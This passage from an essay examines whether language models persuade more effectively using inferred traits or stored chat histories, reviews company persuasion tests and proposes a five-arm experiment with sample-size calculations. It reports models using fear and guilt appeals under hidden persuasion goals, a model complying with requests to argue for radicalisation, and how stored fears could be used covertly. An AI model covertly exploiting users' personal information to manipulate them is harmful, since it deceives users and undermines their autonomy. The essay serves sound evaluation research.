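This treats someone just above the middle as if they were an extreme extravert. It may be more realistic to assume that the benefit grows in proportion to the trait, so the wrong message hardly matters for people near the middle. Someone with an inferred score of s has an expected true score of r × s, so every expected benefit shrinks by the same factor, and the share kept is r.

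| Source of the inferred score | r | Share kept, two halves | Share kept, proportional benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 messages with an ordinary assistant | .117 | 7% | 12% |
| 200 Facebook posts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged | .29 | 19% | 29% |
| 15 messages with a chatbot secretly assessing personality | .443 | 29% | 44% |

These shares are illustrative and were not measured in real campaigns. They need no further correction for noise in the questionnaire if d is the benefit of matching messages to questionnaire scores.

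For the ad for a weekend in Rome, the proportional version would reduce the 0.24-point advantage on a 7-point scale to 0.11 points if traits were inferred by the chatbot that secretly assessed people, and to 0.03 points if they were inferred from ordinary requests to an assistant. A campaign would need a very large sample to detect a difference that small.

Nobody knows whether a mismatched message reduces persuasion as much as a matched one increases it, and this assumption is important. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show how much of the difference comes from matched ads working better and how much from mismatched ads working worse. If a mismatched message does twice as much harm as a matched one does good, the persuader has to be right two times in three to break even. When people are split into two halves on a trait, that takes a correlation of .50, which is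 higher than any in the table. A persuader using those inferred scores would then do better sending everyone the neutral message.

A persuader can improve the odds by targeting only people with extreme inferred scores. If inferred and actual scores correlate at .443, someone whose inferred score is two standard deviations above average has about an 84% chance of actually being in the upper half, and choosing the message by half would keep about 68% of the gain for that person. At a correlation of .117, the chance is only 59%. This is roughly why the 2017 campaigns used likes from the extremes. But few people score that far from average, so this approach excludes most of the audience.

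Political alignment is a better basis for targeting because models infer it more accurately. GPT-4o correctly identified the party of partisan Reddit users about 80% of the time when it could combine their non-political comments. By the same calculation, a persuader choosing between two messages would keep 60% of the gain from matching. Matching messages to political alignment may also make them more persuasive. In one of the 2024 studies, liberals rated climate speeches somewhat higher when the speeches were based on liberal rather than conservative moral values. A difference of one standard deviation in ideology corresponded to a difference of about $2 in the amount people said they would donate, out of a possible $100.

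### Answering someone's own reasons

The calculation applies to a persuader who has to choose a message before hearing from the person, but a chatbot can learn their views first. Suppose someone opposes a universal basic income because they think people would stop working. A persuader with only a personality score might guess that conscientious people worry about idleness and write to all of them about it. A chatbot can ask why the person is opposed and reply with evidence about employment. Because the person has stated the reason, the chatbot doesn't need to estimate any trait, and there is little inference error.

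Even a perfect trait score would be a poor guide to why a person opposes a policy. Two equally conscientious people might oppose the same policy, one because of its cost and the other because they distrust the government. Tailoring the message to conscientiousness would give both the same argument, which might address neither objection.

A model can also find the right argument without asking, by making many arguments. In the first two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, an unrestricted model made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

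Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that messages with more claims may be more persuasive because they are more likely to include the argument a person is most receptive to. If each claim had a 5% chance of being that argument, 12 claims would include it 46% of the time and 37 claims 85% of the time. The message would then seem fitted to the individual, even though the model could not predict which claim would work. The evidence fits other explanations equally well, such as people treating a long list of facts as a sign of a strong case.

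The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the restricted model but made far fewer claims, fewer than five per conversation judging by the reported increase after coaching. They may have chosen better arguments or responded better to what the other person said. But human persuaders who said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Neither this study nor the eight-week experiment compared answering a person's own objections with presenting the same facts in a fixed order, so it is plausible but unproven that answering objections is more persuasive.

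If the effect is real, the personal information most useful to a persuader may be a specific fact about someone rather than a trait score. For example, an assistant might have a saved note that a user is afraid of losing their job. That note would help it choose an argument about basic income much more than an extraversion score would. The note would probably also be more accurate, because most such notes repeat what the user said.

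## How persuasion tests should account for inferred traits

An assistant that has a stored record of a user's fear of losing their job may persuade that user more effectively than the same model could in a first conversation. Companies and governments have mostly tested persuasion in first conversations, so their results may not show how persuasive a model is with someone whose chats it has kept for a year.

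### What companies and governments test

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they check for before releasing a model. In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and biological, nuclear and other weapons. It dropped persuasion in April 2025, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

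OpenAI now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It didn't say which of these criteria persuasion fails, but the last is a likely candidate because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. Fortune (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous safety researcher thought it was reasonable to rely on OpenAI's terms of service and said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

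OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with new laws. The document lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, but calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory" and favours monitoring after release over testing beforehand. It describes no manipulation test, so there is no profile or memory setting to report.

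Monitoring makes sense for influence operations, which can leave traces across many accounts, but it is much less suited to personalised persuasion. A company's logs record what the assistant wrote, but only a comparison group can show what the user would have believed otherwise.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is also OpenAI's public summary for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code linked to the EU's AI Act. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the Act and the code both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. For example, the Act bans techniques that exploit people's vulnerabilities only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The code sets obligations, but each company chooses its own evaluations, and that choice determines whether the tested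 model receives a profile or a memory.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", where severe harm could reasonably result. The definition gives no number for "substantially", and Google describes the threshold as exploratory.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people in Britain, in which 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and 189 read flashcards with common arguments. The chatbot was significantly more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures, but Google found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the threshold.

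Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, then ran nine studies on public policy, investments and food supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers asked participants for their opinions and gave them chances to act on them, such as giving up part of a $3 bonus to support a campaign group the researchers had invented. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements.

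Anthropic's published work includes *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* (2024), in which people rated a claim, read one argument about it and rated the claim again. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in the two large conversational studies by Hackenburg and colleagues. This is what the models in these tests knew about the participants:

| | Format | Profile supplied | Earlier chats or memory |
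|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Conversation | None described | None described |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Conversation of at least five turns | None described | None described |
| Anthropic, 2024 | One written argument | No | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One conversation | In some conditions | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Conversation | Not varied | Not varied |

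In the conversational tests, the models could still learn about people from their messages during the chat. But none of the tests measured how much knowing someone's earlier chats helps a model persuade them. Akbulut and colleagues leave "highly personalised" techniques aimed at vulnerable people to future work.

### A design with five groups

Researchers could measure that gain by randomly dividing people into five groups, or arms. Everyone would first take a personality questionnaire, donate their earlier chats with an assistant, and rate a policy from 0 to 100. The same model would then try to change each person's mind, with different information in each arm:

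| Arm | What the model knows beforehand |
|---|---|
| Generic | Nothing about the person |
| True profile | The person's questionnaire scores |
| Inferred profile | Scores that a model estimated from the person's earlier chats |
| Another person's profile | The scores of a randomly chosen participant |
| Full history | The earlier chats themselves, with no profile |

People in the generic arm also have to donate their chats, because people willing to donate them may be easier or harder to persuade than others. Messages should also be about the same length in every arm. Models that make more factual claims tend to be more persuasive, so a profile could appear to work only because it prompted the model to write more.

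Each comparison between two arms answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| True profile and another person's profile | The benefit of having the right scores |
| True profile and inferred profile | The cost of wrong guesses |
| Inferred profile and generic | The gain for a persuader who has to guess |
| Another person's profile and generic | The net effect of a profile that fits only by chance |
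| Full history and inferred profile | What the chats add to the trait scores |
| Full history and generic | The whole effect of giving the model a memory |

A gain from the true profile would be hard to interpret without the arm that uses another person's profile. A model might write more vividly whenever it is given a description of a particular reader, even if the description is wrong, and this arm controls for that effect.

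The comparison profile should come from a random participant, not from someone with the opposite traits. Most studies of personality-matched ads compared matching ads with opposite ones. If a mismatched message reduces persuasion as much as a matched one increases it, that comparison makes the benefit look twice as large as a comparison with a generic message would.

The random-profile arm can also show whether wrong messages do more harm than right ones do good, which the ad studies left open. Suppose there are two messages and the right one adds 2 points. A random profile leads to the right message half the time. If the wrong message subtracts 2 points, the gains and losses cancel, and the random-profile arm should match the generic one. If it subtracts 4, the random-profile arm should be 1 point lower.

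The full-history arm has no such control. Pages of old chats might change how a model writes even if they contain nothing relevant. A sixth arm could test this with another participant's chats, but the model might reveal private details from them, so invented chats would be safer.

Conversations complicate the design because the model can ask questions in every arm, including the generic one. Comparisons between arms then measure what earlier information adds to whatever the model learns during the chat. A profile may well make more difference when the model writes a single message, because it can't ask questions first.

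### Why trait accuracy belongs beside attitude change

Suppose two companies each find that an inferred profile makes their model 0.2 points more persuasive. The inferred scores correlate with people's questionnaire scores at .10 at the first company and .60 at the second. If the benefit is proportional to this correlation, a perfect profile would add 2 points at the first company but only 0.33 at the second. The first company therefore has reason to worry that its next model may infer traits more accurately, whereas greater accuracy would add little persuasiveness at the second.

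Researchers can't tell these cases apart using the attitude results alone. A finding of no benefit is just as ambiguous, because either the profile was wrong or even an accurate one would have made no difference. The true-profile arm helps, but researchers also need the correlation to predict what would happen as inference improves.

Measuring accuracy takes little extra work because every participant has already supplied a questionnaire and a chat history. With 2,450 people, a correlation of .20 would have a 95% confidence interval from about .16 to .24. Researchers should report accuracy for each trait, along with the accuracy of a guess based only on age and gender.

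Researchers can also check the full-history arm by having the model score the person's traits from the same chats, separately, after the persuasion is over. If the history makes the model more persuasive but its trait scores are inaccurate, it is probably using something else, such as the person's job or an objection they once mentioned.

### How many people the test needs

The main obstacle is sample size. To compare the average attitude in two equally large arms, researchers need about

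n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

people in each, where σ is the standard deviation of the attitude scores and δ is the difference they want to detect. The chance error in the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). The true difference has to be 2.8 times that: 1.96 times to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, and another 0.84 to pass it 80% of the time.

With a standard deviation of 25 on a 100-point scale, the formula gives:

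| Difference to detect | People per arm | Five arms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 390 | 1,950 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 12,250 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 49,000 |
| 0.5 points | 39,200 | 196,000 |

Halving the difference a test must detect quadruples the number of people it needs. Detecting an effect of 14 points, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found for a whole conversation with a model, takes only about 50 people per arm. A test can therefore be large enough to show that a model is persuasive but far too small to show whether personal information made it more persuasive.

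Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had groups of 421 and 189 people. A test of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 6 points, but would detect a true difference of 2 points only about 15% of the time. These figures are rough because Google reported odds ratios, not average attitudes. The test may have been large enough for its purpose, which was to compare a chatbot with flashcards. But if a company gave a chatbot profiles of half the people in a sample that small and found no significant difference, the result would be only weak evidence that the profiles had no effect.

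Dividing 10,101 people among nine studies with three conditions each leaves only about 370 per condition, enough to detect a difference of about 5 points. Pooling all nine studies would lower the detectable difference to 1.7 points, but the results varied so much by subject and country that a pooled average could be misleading. Of the 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 showed significant differences.

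The benefit of a profile is even harder to detect when a model has inferred the profile. Suppose a true profile adds 2 points and a model's inferences correlate with people's scores at .19, the average for GPT-4 on the chat histories of 36 people. If the benefit is proportional to that correlation, the inferred profile adds only 0.38 points, and detecting it takes about 68,000 people per arm. At .443, the correlation for the chatbot that secretly assessed people, it would take about 12,500 per arm.

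It may be more practical to measure the benefit of a true profile and the accuracy of the inferred one separately, then multiply the two. This would give a rough forecast of a gain too small to measure directly, though it assumes that the benefit is proportional to accuracy.

Researchers can also recruit fewer people by adjusting for ratings from before the conversation. If ratings before and after correlate at .8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance, and detecting a 1-point effect takes about 3,500 people per arm instead of 9,800. Making several comparisons requires more people. With four planned comparisons and a correspondingly stricter test for each, the 9,800 would become about 13,900.

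### What simulated users can and can't replace

Language models can simulate the users, which makes a sample of 100,000 affordable. With that many in each arm, chance error would be only about 0.2 points either way. But a larger sample doesn't correct a systematic difference between simulated and real people. If simulated users respond 1 point more strongly to personalised messages than real people do, the test will overestimate the messages' effect by about 1 point.

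Simulated extraverts probably respond to tailored messages differently from real ones. To simulate an extravert, a researcher tells a model to act like one. The persuading model then writes a message for extraverts based on much the same stereotypes. If the simulated extravert responds well, that mostly shows that the two models' stereotypes are similar.

Some evidence suggests that simulated users also change how the persuading model behaves. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in conversations about public policy. With real people, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one such tactic when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did when it had only a hidden goal. Both rates were higher with simulated users, probably because they talk differently from real people.

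Google sensibly used simulated users only to measure how often a model tries to manipulate, and acknowledged that they don't show whether an attempt succeeds. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) also measured attempts in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

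Measuring attempts, however, is a poor substitute for measuring effects on people. In most comparisons by Akbulut and colleagues, instructing the model to use manipulative tactics made it no more persuasive than giving it only the hidden goal. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs. A pilot of the five-arm design with simulated users could show whether the model uses a profile at all and whether it reveals private details.

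### Collecting real chat histories

A test of inferred profiles needs real chats, and people who donate theirs can't consent for everyone they have written about. A chat history may mention a friend's illness or include a colleague's email. Removing names isn't enough to protect the donor or these other people.

Researchers could avoid holding most of this material if a company ran the test inside its own product, with each participant's permission, and shared only the attitude ratings, questionnaire scores and inferred scores. But outsiders couldn't then check what the model had used, so an independent auditor would need access to at least a sample of the conversations.

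Informed consent is harder when the experiment depends on hidden persuasion. If people know that a chatbot will use their history to change their mind about a basic income, they may resist. But the consent form doesn't need to name the topic. It could say that some messages will try to influence them and may draw on their earlier chats. In the ad experiments, warning people about targeting did not remove its advantage, so this disclosure might not spoil the result. The warning should be the same in every arm.

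Participants should also learn afterwards what happened in the test. Akbulut and colleagues explained this in a video and in writing, and used a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. In a test with real histories, participants should also see which facts about them the model used and be able to withdraw their data.

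Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used invented funds and supplements. Ethical tests will therefore still tend to cover mild influence on fairly robust people, although the greatest concern is serious influence on vulnerable people. Google DeepMind says it is exploring how to study deeply held beliefs ethically (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*).

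People who donate their chats also tend to be young. Random assignment makes the study arms comparable, but it doesn't make the donors representative of all users.

### Whether to measure personalisation separately

There is a good case for measuring only the overall effect. Someone talked into a bad investment is harmed as much by a generic argument as by a tailored one. The overall effect is also much larger than the effect of personalisation, so measuring it takes far fewer participants. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added little compared with better training and more information. A company with 600 participants would learn more by testing several topics than by dividing the participants into five arms.

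But this argument works only if the test resembles the product. An assistant with a long memory may be more persuasive than the same model without one. If so, a test with memory switched off would not measure the product's overall effect. Google's threshold covers change "over the course of interactions with the model", yet in its published test each person had only one conversation. At a minimum, tests should give the model the same memory it will have with its users.

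Averages can also hide harm to a minority. An average shift of 1 point could mean that everyone moved by 1 point, or that one person in twenty moved by 20 and the rest didn't move. Personal information could produce the second pattern if it helps a model find the few people whom a particular argument will affect. To detect a 2-point effect within a group that makes up a tenth of users, researchers would need 24,500 people per arm from the general population, or 2,450 if they recruited only from that group.

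Another reason to account for inferred traits is that an assistant can use them covertly. Users can't discount an appeal to their fears if they don't know that the assistant has stored those fears. There is still little evidence that covert use of inferred traits makes an assistant more persuasive, and the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion didn't vary personalisation.

A company can't tell from a single overall persuasion score whether its model persuades by piling up facts or by using information about the user, and the two problems need different remedies. Checking the facts helps with the first, but restricting the model's memory will do little. For the second, users need control over which stored information the model can draw on.

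For most releases, a test with two arms, the generic message and the full history, would be a reasonable compromise. With 2,450 people in each arm, it would need 4,900 people, less than half the number in the nine Google DeepMind studies. If the two arms came out equal, the 95% confidence interval would rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points on average. If the history did make the model more persuasive, the other three arms would then be worth adding to test whether trait scores were responsible.
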